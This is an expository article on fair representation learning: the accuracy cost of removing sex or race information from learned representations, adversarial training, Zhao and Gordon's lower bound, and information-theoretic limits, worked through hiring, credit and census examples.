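# The trade-off between fairness and accuracy when group information is removed from learned representations

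## What it means to remove group information from a representation

Fair representation learning is a branch of machine learning that transforms data about people so that a model can no longer use their sex, race or other protected characteristic, but can still predict something useful about them. This often makes the predictions less accurate, because the outcome being predicted (income, loan repayment, disease) may be more common in one group than in another. Researchers disagree about how much of that loss is unavoidable, and about whether accuracy is the right way to measure it.

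An employer that does not want its résumé-screening software to favor either sex can delete the sex column and the names, but the remaining text can still reveal an applicant's sex. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, tested this with 709,000 résumés from eight American IT firms. They paired men's and women's résumés with similar degrees, fields of study, experience and skills, so that occupation alone would not separate the sexes, and then trained classifiers to predict the applicant's sex. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random woman's résumé as more likely female than a random man's, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple word-count model scored 0.85 on the full text and 0.75 after the researchers removed names, gendered words such as "waitress", and hobbies. A language model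 trained on the same stripped text scored 0.82. The word "Wellesley", the name of a women's college, suggested that the applicant was a woman, while "forklift" suggested a man.

They deleted more features, and the sex classifier's AUROC fell to 0.54 once the 40,000 most predictive of sex were gone. But the screening model, which predicts who gets a callback, had already started to perform worse when the AUROC dropped below about 0.7. The 0.54 probably understates how much information about sex remained, because they did not retrain the sex classifier after each deletion, and a retrained one might have found other clues. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, ran 18 newer language models on anonymised Singaporean résumés and found that hobbies and activities helped the models infer gender.

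Lenders face the same difficulty. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) predicted gender from the other columns of 30,000 Taiwanese credit records. Age, marital status and credit limit were among the most useful columns. They take this as proof that blindness to gender fails, but their best AUROC was 0.65, a weak signal.

However, many features that are each barely related to a protected attribute can together predict it well, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fair machine learning. Suppose that each feature follows a bell curve in both groups, with the group averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. If the groups are of equal size, the best guess of someone's group is right 54% of the time from one feature, 84% from 100 independent features, and 98% from 400. A model trained on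 that many features can infer the deleted attribute whenever it helps to predict the target. *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* (Ovchinnikov, 2022) even describes simulations in which lenders barred from using gender data discriminated more by gender, and earned slightly less, than lenders free to use it.

### The setting

X is the data about a person, here the résumé. Y is the label to predict, such as whether the applicant is qualified. A is the person's group, here sex. Z is the representation, the list of numbers that a model computes from X and uses to predict Y.

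In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) trained a neural network to predict income from census records with 114 numbers per person. The network passed each record through layers of 500, 200 and then 100 units, and a simple classifier made the prediction from the last 100 numbers. Those 100 numbers are Z. Nobody chose or named them; the network learned to compute numbers from which the classifier could easily predict income. For a résumé, Z might be an embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to encode a text.

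An organization can also share a representation without sharing the original data. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) describes a credit bureau that cleans the data, a bank that makes loan decisions from the cleaned version only, and a government regulator that oversees the arrangement. If the bureau has removed the group information, the bank can focus solely on accuracy. In this sense, a representation Z is fair if it is statistically independent of A, or nearly so. If A is sex, for example, Z has the same or nearly the same distribution among men as among women.

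### Three criteria, counted on 200 people

The usual criteria for fairness apply to predictions, so some counts help. Suppose the employer's model screens 100 men and 100 women, with these (invented) results:

| | Qualified, shortlisted | Qualified, rejected | Unqualified, shortlisted | Unqualified, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 54 | 6 | 8 | 32 |
| 100 women | 36 | 4 | 12 | 48 |

The base rate is the share of a group's members whose label is positive, whatever the model predicts. Here it is 60% for men and 40% for women, so the base-rate gap, written Δ, is 0.20.

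Demographic parity requires the model to give positive predictions to both groups at the same rate. The model fails this criterion because it shortlists 62 men and 48 women, a parity gap of 0.14. Equalized odds requires equal rates only among people with the same label. The model satisfies it, shortlisting 90% of qualified people of each sex (54 of 60 men and 36 of 40 women) and 20% of unqualified people of each sex. Accuracy parity requires equal error rates. The model narrowly misses it, with 14 errors on men and 16 on women, because it errs more often on unqualified people and more of the women are unqualified.

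If the employer now requires 55 places for each sex, seven men lose their places and seven women gain them. Suppose five of those men and two of those women are qualified. Demographic parity then holds, but the model shortlists 82% of qualified men and 95% of qualified women, and total errors rise from 30 to 36. A perfect model would satisfy equalized odds and accuracy parity by shortlisting all 60 qualified men and all 40 qualified women, but it would miss demographic parity by exactly Δ.

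Demographic parity also does not restrict which members of each group are selected. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a company that selects carefully from one group and carelessly from the other, at equal rates. The company satisfies demographic parity, but the carelessly selected group ends up with a poor track record.

### From one representation to every classifier

Fair representations became a popular way to achieve demographic parity because of a short argument. Any yes-or-no classifier built on Z assigns yes to some set of Z-values, and its positive rate in a group is the share of that group whose Z falls in the set. If Z has the same distribution in both groups, the two shares are equal for any set, so every classifier built on Z satisfies demographic parity, even one designed to discriminate. The guarantee no longer holds if the decision-maker can also use other data, such as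 the applicant's sex, to set a separate threshold for each sex.

When independence is only approximate, the guarantee weakens by a known amount. McNamara and colleagues consider the rule for guessing A from Z that has the lowest error rate, averaged over the two groups. If that average is b, no classifier built on Z can have a parity gap above 1 − 2b. If A can't be guessed better than chance, b is 0.5 and the gap must be zero. At b = 0.45, the gap can reach 0.10. The bound is tight because the guessing rule is itself a classifier built on Z, and its gap is exactly 1 − 2b.

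Equalized odds instead requires Z to have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same label. When base rates differ between the groups, any Z that meets this condition and helps predict Y will still carry some information about A.

The employer could instead constrain the output of a single classifier, as in the shortlist with 55 places for each sex. This balances the shares for one set of Z-values but does not constrain the shares for other sets. Z could still contain sex as one of its 100 numbers, and another classifier trained on Z could use it.

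Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, observed this in the health records of more than 60,000 patients, with age above or below 70 as A. They trained a network to predict an index of mortality risk, with a penalty for unfair outputs. They then froze its representation and trained ordinary classifiers on it for ten new targets, each a type of insurance claim. On average, these classifiers were about as unfair, by equalized odds, as classifiers trained on a representation learned without the penalty. A separate network predicted the age group from the penalised representation with 78.4% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for the unpenalised one. Always predicting the larger group would be about 74% accurate.

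The same researchers did better with a representation trained directly to make A hard to guess. It gave the fairest predictions on seven of the ten targets, but age could still be guessed from it with 76.1% accuracy, so the removal was far from complete.

### How removal is done

The idea goes back to *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013), which sought a representation that loses whatever identifies a person as a member of the protected group while "retaining as much other information as possible". Its setting also has two parties, an impartial one that builds the representation and a vendor that may use nothing else. The representation Z gives each person's probabilities of being assigned to each of a small set of prototypes, which are typical points in the space of the data. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms: the difference between the groups' average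 assignments to each prototype, the error in reconstructing X from Z, and the error in predicting Y.

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, replaced the prototypes with a neural network and the comparison of averages with a second network, the adversary, which learns to predict A from Z. In its simplest form, the training loss has two parts:

total loss = (error in predicting Y from Z) − ρ × (adversary's error in predicting A from Z)

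The weight ρ sets the importance of removing A relative to predicting Y accurately. Training alternates between two steps. One updates the adversary to predict A better while holding the rest of the model fixed. The other holds the adversary fixed and updates the feature extractor and classifier to lower the total loss, which means predicting Y better and making the adversary worse at predicting A. With ρ = 0, the model trains as it ordinarily would. Zhao and Gordon tried values of ρ from 0.1 to 50.

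The loss needs the term for Y because the model could otherwise defeat any adversary by giving everyone the same Z, which would be fair but useless. Many versions also add the reconstruction term from 2013. Madras and colleagues needed it for their ten new targets because, without it, adversarial training tends to remove all information unrelated to the original label. For equalized odds, they also gave the adversary the true label as an input.

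Adversarial training is hard to balance. Edwards and Storkey note that an adversary that is too good leaves the feature extractor with almost no gradient, the signal that shows which way to adjust, while one that is too poor supplies a useless gradient. They don't prove that alternating between training the two converges. Even if one adversary fails to predict group membership from the representation, a stronger one might succeed, so the failure doesn't establish that the representation is independent of group. McNamara and colleagues point out that this creates a perverse incentive, because a company that cares only about accuracy can make its representation look fair by testing it with a weak learner.

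Researchers therefore often check the finished Z with a newly trained classifier, or probe. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses both adversarial training and probes on a model pretrained for tabular data. Probes on the original model's embeddings predicted the sensitive attribute with an AUROC of 0.746. After adversarial training, the embeddings carried less information about the attribute and still predicted the target. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) names the other common technique as disentanglement, which separates group-related information from other information inside Z.

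Both techniques require control over training. Someone who has only a finished model can instead edit its embeddings, for example by deleting the directions along which men and women differ, which is called concept erasure. An edit may achieve little if it removes the wrong information. When Parasurama and Sedoc replaced ordinary word embeddings with ones edited to remove gender, the AUROC for guessing an applicant's sex fell from 0.68 to 0.67.

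### Two extreme cases

The effect of removing group information on accuracy depends on how the label Y relates to group membership A. At one extreme, Y equals A, so all 100 men are qualified and none of the 100 women are. The base-rate gap Δ is 1. A representation independent of A is then also independent of Y and can't help predict the label. A classifier that uses it must shortlist the same share of men and women, so each additional man it rightly accepts comes with a woman it wrongly accepts. It makes 100 errors on 200 people whatever share it shortlists, as many as a model that accepts everyone. Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on error, which grows with Δ, is largest in this case.

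At the other extreme, Y is independent of A, and Δ is zero. If X fully determines Y (the noiseless case), removing group information need not reduce accuracy, because Z can be the correct label itself, which is independent of A and predicts Y perfectly.

When labels are noisy, demographic parity can reduce accuracy even if the groups have equal base rates. Suppose that 40 of the 100 men and 40 of the 100 women are qualified, and that the men's records identify the qualified ones exactly, while the women's records contain no information about who is qualified. The most accurate rule shortlists the 40 qualified men and no women, and makes 40 errors. Under demographic parity, the best rule shortlists the same men and 40 women chosen at random. On average it makes 48 errors, because it misses 24 qualified women and accepts 24 unqualified ones. The eight extra errors come entirely from the difference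 in how well the records, X, predict qualification in each group.

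## The view that the cost is inherent when base rates differ

In most real tasks the label is neither identical to the group nor independent of it. High incomes, for example, are more common among men than among women, but many men have low incomes and many women have high ones. Researchers had observed in experiments that demographic parity reduces accuracy on such tasks, but they could not say how much of the reduction was necessary. In 2019 Zhao and Gordon proved a lower bound. If a classifier satisfies demographic parity, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the base-rate gap:

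error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ Δ

The sum on the left is the joint error. The two groups' error rates add up to Δ or more, so they can't both be below Δ/2.

The employer has 100 male and 100 female applicants, of whom 60 men and 40 women are qualified. Any rule that shortlists both sexes at the same rate therefore makes at least 20 errors, and at least 10 of them fall on one sex.

In the extended version of 2022, Zhao and Gordon compare the theorem to the uncertainty principle in physics, which limits how precisely a particle's position and momentum can both be known. The likeness is loose, and Zhao (2024) calls the analogy "improper" in the lecture slides *Algorithmic Fairness*, but a low error in one group does force a higher error in the other. When Δ is 0.20, a fair rule that is wrong about 5% of men must be wrong about at least 15% of women.

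### The proof

The proof starts with a single group. Suppose 60 of the 100 men are qualified. If a rule shortlists 50 men, it misses at least 10 qualified men. If it shortlists 70, at least 10 of them are unqualified. The number of errors is always at least the difference between the number of men shortlisted and the number qualified.

This holds in general because a classifier can make only two kinds of error. Each false positive adds one person to the shortlist who should not be there, and each false negative leaves out one who should. The number shortlisted minus the number qualified is therefore the number of false positives minus the number of false negatives. That difference, whatever its sign, can't be larger than the two numbers added together, which is the total number of errors. If p is the group's base rate and q is the rate at which the classifier gives it positive predictions,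 then

|p − q| ≤ error in the group

Now take both groups, with base rates p₀ and p₁. Demographic parity means that they share a single rate of positive predictions, q. On a number line, the distance from p₀ to q plus the distance from q to p₁ is at least the direct distance from p₀ to p₁. Mathematicians call this the triangle inequality. The direct distance is Δ, so

Δ = |p₀ − p₁| ≤ |p₀ − q| + |q − p₁| ≤ error in group 0 + error in group 1

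For example, if the employer reserves 55 places for each sex, the first inequality implies at least 5 errors on men (60 qualified, 55 places) and at least 15 on women (40 qualified, 55 places). The employer's earlier shortlist, which also had 55 places for each sex, had 17 errors on men and 19 on women, a total of 36 compared with the minimum of 20.

### Why a better model doesn't help

The proof uses only the two base rates and the shared rate of positive predictions, so it does not depend on how the classifier works. The representation Z can come from an adversarially trained network, or it can be X itself, in which case the theorem applies to a classifier trained on the raw records. The theorem also applies to classifiers that make some decisions at random, and to methods that constrain the classifier's output instead of changing the representation.

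According to Zhao, the bound holds regardless of the algorithm, its computing resources, or the number of training examples. A larger network or more data may help a model work out who is qualified, but they don't affect the bound because they don't change how many men and women are qualified, which is all it depends on.

Suppose 60 male and 40 female applicants are qualified for a job. A recruiter who knew for certain which applicants were qualified would still make 20 errors if she had to shortlist equal numbers of men and women. These errors come from the conflict between the labels and the requirement of equal numbers, not from poor prediction.

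There are two ways to avoid this trade-off, and both change the problem. One is to adopt another fairness criterion, such as equalized odds or accuracy parity, which a perfect predictor satisfies. The other is to change the base rates. Zhao and Gordon suggest, as future work, giving some people more weight during training so that the base rates balance. This might produce a better representation, but any classifier that achieves demographic parity among the actual applicants would still have a joint error of at least Δ among them.

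### When a classifier reaches the bound

A fair classifier's joint error is exactly Δ when both inequalities in the proof become equalities. This requires all the errors within each group to be of one kind, because false positives and false negatives partly cancel in the count of people shortlisted. It also requires the shared rate q to lie between the two base rates.

The all-knowing recruiter can meet both conditions. If she shortlists 60 people of each sex, she makes no errors on men and accepts 20 unqualified women. If she shortlists 50 of each, she rejects 10 qualified men and accepts 10 unqualified women. If she shortlists 40 of each, she rejects 20 qualified men and makes no errors on women. The total is 20 errors in all three cases. If she shortlists 70 of each, she accepts 10 unqualified men and 30 unqualified women, and the total rises to 40. The theorem gives the smallest possible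 total but does not determine how the errors are divided between the two groups. Both groups have an error rate of Δ/2 only when she shortlists 50 of each.

Zhao and Gordon first showed that the bound can't be improved, using the extreme case where Y equals A and accepting everyone gives a joint error of exactly Δ. In the 2022 version, they also use the best unconstrained classifier for each group to construct a randomised fair classifier that is as accurate as possible. To fill 50 places for each sex, for example, the recruiter could reject each of the 60 qualified men with probability 1/6 and accept each of the 60 unqualified women with the same probability. She has no better way to choose among the men if she knows only which ones are qualified.

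This classifier also needs each person's group as an input, as Zhao points out. Suppose, for example, that each record states only whether the applicant is qualified, and the model isn't given the applicant's sex. It can then only accept qualified people at one rate and unqualified people at another. Since more of the men are qualified, men and women are accepted at equal rates overall only if those two rates are the same, which means ignoring the record. On average the model then makes 100 errors on the 200 people, five times as many as the bound requires. So although the aim is a representation Z without information about sex, the model that computes Z may need sex, or good clues to it, as an input to remove that information with little loss of accuracy.

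### Group sizes and more than two groups

An employer or a bank usually cares about the overall error, in which larger groups weigh more. Zhao and Gordon chose the joint error because the overall error can be low even when the error for a minority is high. Zhao derives from the theorem that the overall error is at least Δ multiplied by the smaller group's share of the population, so the bound is tiny when that share is tiny.

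Suppose 990 men and 10 women apply, with base rates of 60% and 40% as before. The all-knowing recruiter shortlists the 594 qualified men, who make up 60% of the men. Parity then requires her to shortlist six women, but only four are qualified, so she makes two errors. The overall error rate is 0.2%, but the error rate for women is 20%. The joint error is 0.20, the same as if the groups were equal in size.

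For more than two groups there is no simple formula like Δ. Zhao and Gordon show that linear programming, a standard method for minimising a sum under constraints, can still find the lower bound efficiently. With a yes-or-no label, the program finds the single rate of positive predictions that is closest overall to the groups' base rates.

### When parity is only approximate

Adversarial training rarely achieves exact parity, so the result needs a version for classifiers that come close. Let the groups' rates of positive predictions be q₀ and q₁, which differ by the parity gap. The route along the number line from p₀ to p₁ now has three parts instead of two, from p₀ to q₀, from q₀ to q₁, and from q₁ to p₁. The same argument gives

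joint error ≥ Δ − parity gap

The bound is zero for a perfect classifier, whose parity gap is Δ. Each percentage point by which the employer narrows the gap raises the bound by one percentage point but may not raise the actual error. The employer's first shortlist, which ignored parity, had a gap of 0.14 and so a lower bound of 0.06, but its joint error was 0.30.

A classifier with a parity gap as large as Δ can still be inaccurate, because it could shortlist 60 men and 40 women but choose the wrong people. Zhao and Gordon leave open whether some further condition would guarantee a small joint error without making the parity gap larger than Δ.

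The parity gap belongs to one classifier, whereas a credit bureau that publishes a representation would want a statement about every classifier that a bank might train on it. For this, Zhao and Gordon use the total variation distance between the groups' representations. To find it, one looks for the set of Z-values for which the share of men whose Z falls in the set differs most from the share of women. The difference between those two shares is the distance. No classifier built on Z can have a parity gap larger than this distance, so

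joint error ≥ Δ − distance between the groups' representations

The distance equals 1 − 2b, where b is the average error of the best rule for guessing A from Z. This is also the limit that McNamara and colleagues put on the parity gap. With the employer's Δ of 0.20, if the best rule guesses sex wrongly 45% of the time, the distance is 0.10 and any classifier built on Z has a joint error of at least 0.10. If the best rule is wrong only 40% of the time, the distance is 0.20 and the bound falls to zero.

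Zhao and Gordon also prove two other bounds, using the Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger distances. These bounds are much weaker when the representation is perfectly fair. For the employer, they guarantee joint errors of at least about 0.015 and 0.010, compared with 0.20 from the total variation distance.

Zhao and Gordon conclude from these results that "the better the representation, the larger the joint error". The theorems show only that the lower bound on joint error rises as the groups' representations become more alike. A classifier whose error is already well above that bound could become fairer without becoming less accurate.

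### The experiment on census records

Zhao and Gordon looked for the trade-off with their income-predicting network. They trained it on 30,162 people and tested it on 15,060 from the UCI Adult dataset, a standard collection from the 1994 US census. The label Y is positive if a person earns at least $50,000 a year, and A is the person's sex. The base rate is 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women, so Δ is 0.197. Men make up 67.3% of the data.

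Zhao and Gordon compared the ordinary network with versions trained against an adversary, a small network with one hidden layer of 50 units. They varied only ρ, the weight on making the adversary fail, and kept everything else the same, including the learning rate, batch size and length of training. The last column below is Δ minus the parity gap, which is the lower bound on the joint error in that row.

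| Weight ρ | Overall error | Joint error | Parity gap | Lower bound on joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

Without an adversary, the network gave men positive predictions far more often than women, and its parity gap of 0.189 was almost as large as the gap in the labels. An adversary weight of 0.1 changed almost nothing. A weight of 5 cut the parity gap to 0.032 but raised the overall error from 0.157 to 0.166, or about 135 more errors on the 15,060 test records.

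At a weight of 50 the parity gap was 0.028, a further reduction of 0.004, which is small enough to be due to chance in a test set of this size. But the overall error rose to 0.201, about 530 more errors than at a weight of 5. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would have no parity gap and an overall error of 0.246. The network trained with a weight of 5 had lost about a tenth of its advantage in accuracy over that model, and the one trained with a weight of 50 had lost half.

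Parity itself can't account for the errors that the higher weight added. The gap that remains in the predictions of the network trained with a weight of 5 could be closed by switching the predictions of 3.2% of the women, chosen at random, from the more common kind to the other. Even if every change were a mistake, the overall error would rise by only about 0.010, because women are a third of the data. Parity would then be exact and the overall error would be at most about 0.177, compared with 0.201 at the higher weight.

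The heavier weight may have removed more information about sex from Z, and so protected against other classifiers that someone might train on Z later. The parity gap doesn't measure this protection, and the table doesn't show whether the heavier weight provided it. But for predicting income, such protection need not cause more errors than parity does. The adjusted predictions in the previous paragraph are independent of sex, so a model could use them as its representation. Z would then be a single yes or no, of little use for any other purpose, but no classifier built on it could violate parity. The extra errors at a weight of 50 therefore come from this training method, and a better one could have avoided at least some of them.

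### Total error and excess error

Zhao and Gordon describe their results as consistent with the theory. Any results would be, apart from small deviations due to sampling, because a correct lower bound holds for every classifier. Comparing the size of the bound with the size of the errors is more informative, and the two show little relation here. Between the network without an adversary and the one with an adversary weight of 5, the lower bound rose by 0.157 and the joint error by only 0.020. Between weights of 5 and 50, the bound rose by 0.004 and the joint error by 0.065.

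This is because the theorem limits the total error of a fair classifier, whereas a trade-off concerns the excess error that the fairness requirement adds. Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022) draw this distinction in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*. They ask whether a loss of performance is inherent or comes from the algorithm, and define the inherent part as the lowest error any fair classifier can achieve minus the lowest error any classifier can achieve.

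In the noiseless case, the best unconstrained classifier makes no errors, so parity causes every error that the theorem requires. The view that the cost is inherent is therefore correct without qualification in this case, which is that of the all-knowing recruiter. Xian and colleagues note that parity does not reduce accuracy in the noiseless case if and only if the base rates are equal.

However, census records don't determine a person's income. The network without an adversary already had a joint error of 0.275, above Δ. A fair classifier with the same joint error would satisfy the theorem, so the theorem doesn't show that the error had to rise when Zhao and Gordon added the adversary. It may have had to rise for some other reason.

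The joint error of 0.275 comes from one network, and nobody knows the error of the best possible classifier on these records. If some unconstrained model had a joint error below 0.197, the theorem would guarantee that any classifier satisfying parity has a higher joint error than that model. Such a model's joint error would be more than a quarter lower than that of Zhao and Gordon's network.

With noisy labels, parity can even be free when the base rates differ. Suppose the employer's records sort applicants only into strong and weak, with these (invented) numbers:

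| | Strong record, qualified | Strong record, unqualified | Weak record, qualified | Weak record, unqualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 45 | 5 | 15 | 35 |
| 100 women | 35 | 15 | 5 | 45 |

As before, 60 men and 40 women are qualified, and Δ is 0.20. Among both men and women, most people with strong records are qualified and most people with weak records are not. The most accurate rule therefore shortlists everyone with a strong record, even if the employer also knows each applicant's sex. It shortlists 50 men and 50 women, so it satisfies demographic parity without being required to. It makes 20 errors on each sex, for a joint error of 0.40, twice the lower bound, but its excess error is zero.

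The record in this example is also a fair representation, since half of each sex has a strong record. Removing sex loses some information. A man with a strong record has a 90% chance of being qualified, and a woman with one has a 70% chance. A model that can't tell them apart would give both the same estimate. But both chances are above 50%, so the decision is the same and accuracy does not fall. Xian and colleagues likewise point out that accuracy can stay the same even when the distribution of such chances differs between the groups.

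There can be a cost even when base rates are equal, as in the earlier example with 40 qualified people of each sex, so Δ alone does not determine the cost when labels are noisy.

The theorem gives a minimum for the excess error, which is Δ minus the joint error of the best unconstrained classifier, whenever that difference is positive. This minimum is largest when the base rates are far apart and the labels are easy to predict. Zhao and Gordon mention criminal justice as a setting in which the bound could be large, but Δ is 0.129 in the records Zhao uses to illustrate that setting, which cover reoffending among black and white defendants in Florida. The theorem then guarantees only that a fair classifier is wrong about at least about 6.5% of the people in one of the groups. Reoffending is hard to predict, so an unconstrained classifier may make at least as many errors. On the census records,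 by contrast, if an unconstrained model had a joint error of 0.10, exact parity would add at least 0.097.

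## How the link between label and group sets the size of the cost

The loss that a fairness requirement adds depends on the base-rate gap Δ, but also on how well the data predict the label and on how one measures the loss. The lower bound on joint error does not determine this excess error, but later work calculates it, in some settings exactly.

### The loss in bits

Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, measured how much a representation reveals about the label, instead of counting the mistakes of one classifier. Their unit is the bit, and their measure of uncertainty is entropy, written H. If a yes-or-no variable is "yes" with probability p, its entropy is

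H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, an event with a 25% chance has 0.81 bits, and a certain event has 0 bits. The mutual information I(Y;Z) is the average number of bits by which learning Z reduces the entropy of Y.

They start with the noiseless case, and assume that X determines the group A as well as the label Y. Without a fairness requirement, Z could simply be Y and keep all H(Y) bits. If Z must be independent of A, the most it can keep is

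largest I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − Δ·H(A)

The loss is therefore Δ·H(A), which is everything when Y equals A and nothing when the two are independent.

A representation with only three values reaches this limit. In the census records, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have a high income. Call the three values "yes", "depends" and "no", and assign them like this:

| Value of Z | Share of men | Share of women | Income of these men | Income of these women |
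|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 11.3% | 11.3% | High | High |
| Depends | 19.7% | 19.7% | High | Low |
| No | 69.0% | 69.0% | Low | Low |

All the high-income women get "yes", along with a random 36% of the high-income men. The other high-income men and a random 22% of the low-income women get "depends". Everyone else gets "no". Each value is equally common among men and women, so Z is independent of sex.

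"Yes" and "no" show whether a person's income is high or low. "Depends" means that the income is high if the person is a man and low if she is a woman. Z contains no information about sex, so the income of people in the "depends" group is exactly as uncertain as their sex. Men make up 67.3% of the data and women 32.7%, so that uncertainty, H(A), is 0.91 bits. The "depends" group contains 19.7% of people, so the average loss is 0.197 × 0.91, or about 0.18 bits. Since 24.6% of people have a high income, H(Y) is 0.80 bits, and Z keeps about 0.62 bits of that.

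No other fair representation keeps more information about income. Suppose Z is independent of sex, and that Z and sex together determine income. (If they don't, appending a suitable random number to Z makes them do so, without reducing what Z reveals about income.) Each value of Z then implies one income for a man and one for a woman. Because Z has the same distribution in both groups, the values that imply a high income for a man must cover 31.0% of people, and those that imply one for a woman must cover 11.3%. At least 19.7% of people must therefore have a value that implies a high income for a man and a low one for a woman. For these people, knowing Z leaves income as uncertain as sex.

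A model that outputs probabilities is usually trained on cross-entropy, which penalises a forecast by −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true label. The lowest average cross-entropy that any predictor can reach from Z is H(Y) − I(Y;Z), so each lost bit raises this minimum by one bit. On the census records, in the noiseless case, the minimum would be at least 0.18 bits for a fair representation and zero for the best unconstrained one.

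The factor H(A) makes the loss largest when the groups are equal in size. With 990 male and 10 female applicants, H(A) is 0.08 bits, and the loss for a gap of 0.20 is only 0.016 bits.

### Keeping the whole label

If the representation Z must instead keep everything about the label Y, anyone with Z can recover Y and use it to guess the group A. Z therefore leaks at least I(A;Y) bits about A, and setting Z equal to Y leaks exactly this much.

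On the census records, the leak is 0.037 bits out of the 0.91 bits of H(A). For the employer with 100 male and 100 female applicants, of whom 60 men and 40 women are qualified, it is 0.029 bits out of 1. To prevent this leak entirely, the employer would have to lose 0.20 bits of information about who is qualified, about seven times the size of the leak.

However, a leak of 0.029 bits is large enough to matter. McNamara and colleagues prove an upper limit on the parity gap that depends on how uncertain A remains given Z. For two groups of equal size and a leak of 0.029 bits, the limit is 0.20, which equals the gap when the employer shortlists the qualified applicants. A leak of 0.01 bits, about a third as large, still allows a gap of up to 0.12. The limit is much weaker for groups of unequal size. With the census split, it allows a gap of 0.51 even when Z leaks nothing and the actual gap must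 be zero.

A model can also fall between the two extremes by encoding a random half of the people with the three-valued Z and the other half with Y itself, and recording which encoding it used. On the census records, this would halve the loss to 0.09 bits and leak 0.018 bits. Varying the proportion gives every point on the straight line between the extremes. Some representations may do better than this line, and Zhao and colleagues do not find the exact frontier for yes-or-no labels.

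### When a small leak is allowed

Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*, study this middle ground. They allow Z to leak up to ε bits about A, and ask how much it can then reveal about Y. Their upper limit is

I(Y;Z) ≤ H(Y|A) + ε

Here H(Y|A) is the entropy that remains in the label once the group is known. The bound holds because Z can't contain more information about Y alone than about Y and A together. The information it contains about both is the information about A, which is at most ε, plus the information about Y given A, which is at most H(Y|A).

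On the census records, H(Y|A) is 0.77 bits. With a leak of 0.037 bits, the limit is exact because it equals H(Y), 0.80 bits. With no leak, the limit is 0.77 bits, well above the 0.62 bits that a fair representation can keep. Zamani and colleagues also give a tighter limit for any number of groups and labels when there is no leak. For two groups and a yes-or-no label, it equals H(Y) − Δ·H(A), the same as the formula above.

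They also construct representations that guarantee a minimum amount of retained information about the label. This minimum matches the upper limit when the label determines the group, as in their example where Y is a digit from 0 to 9 and A is which of three sets contains the digit. Removing A then loses exactly the information that the label and the group share. But a yes-or-no label can determine which of two groups someone belongs to only if the label and the group are equivalent. On the census records, the main guarantee for zero leakage is H(Y) − H(A), which is negative and therefore gives no useful minimum. The constructions may also use the true label as an input, which a deployed model can do only if X determines the label.

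Their strongest reason for tolerating a leak is an example in which perfect parity leaves no information in Z. It requires the model to compute Z from X alone. X must also have as many possible values as A, and the distribution of A must differ suitably across the values of X. The simplest case is a record with a single yes-or-no entry, where "yes" is more common among men than among women. Any Z that is independent of sex must then ignore the entry.

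The recruiter is in this position when her records state only whether each applicant is qualified, and not their sex. If the representation must be exactly independent of sex, she can keep none of the 1 bit of label information. If she passes on the entry for a random 10% of applicants and marks the rest "unknown", she keeps 0.1 bits and leaks 0.003 bits about sex. But if she knew each applicant's sex, the three-valued representation would let her keep 0.8 bits and leak nothing.

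### Numerical labels

When the label is a number, such as income in dollars, the usual measure of loss is squared error. Zhao and colleagues prove a similar result for this case. Let ρ be the correlation between A and Y. If Z reveals nothing about the average value of A, then even in the noiseless case

squared error ≥ ρ² × variance of Y

If the correlation ρ between the group A and the label Y is 0.3, removing A from the representation loses at least 9% of the variance of Y, the share (ρ²) that a straight-line prediction of Y from A alone would explain. In one dataset of 1,823 law students, A is sex and Y is the undergraduate grade average. The reported figures imply a correlation of about 0.17, so removing A would lose at least about 3% of the variance of Y. Conversely, a representation that keeps all the variance of Y must keep at least a share ρ² of the variance of A.

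For the points in between, let α be the share of the variance of A that Z may still explain. For α between 0 and ρ², the bound simplifies to

share of Y's variance that Z explains ≤ (ρ√α + √((1 − ρ²)(1 − α)))²

At a correlation of 0.3, this gives:

| Share of A's variance that Z may explain | Minimum loss of Y's variance |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0% |
| 1% | 4.1% |
| 4% | 1.1% |
| 9% | 0% |

Most of the loss in accuracy comes from removing the last traces of group information. Allowing Z to explain 1% of the variance of A avoids more than half of that loss.

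If Y and A are weighted sums of features that jointly follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), every point on this curve can be reached by some representation. Some of these representations use randomness. Sex can't meet this condition because it takes only two values, while a weighted sum of such features also follows a bell curve. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that the curve can be reached under broader conditions. Whether or not this holds for sex, no representation can beat the curve.

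*Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet, 2020) gives an exact solution for demographic parity itself. The method starts from the best unconstrained prediction for each person, given X and A, and gives both groups the same distribution of predictions with the smallest possible loss of accuracy. With two groups, it pairs the man at each percentile of the men's predictions with the woman at the same percentile of the women's. Both receive the average of their two predictions, weighted by group size. This keeps the order of people within each group.

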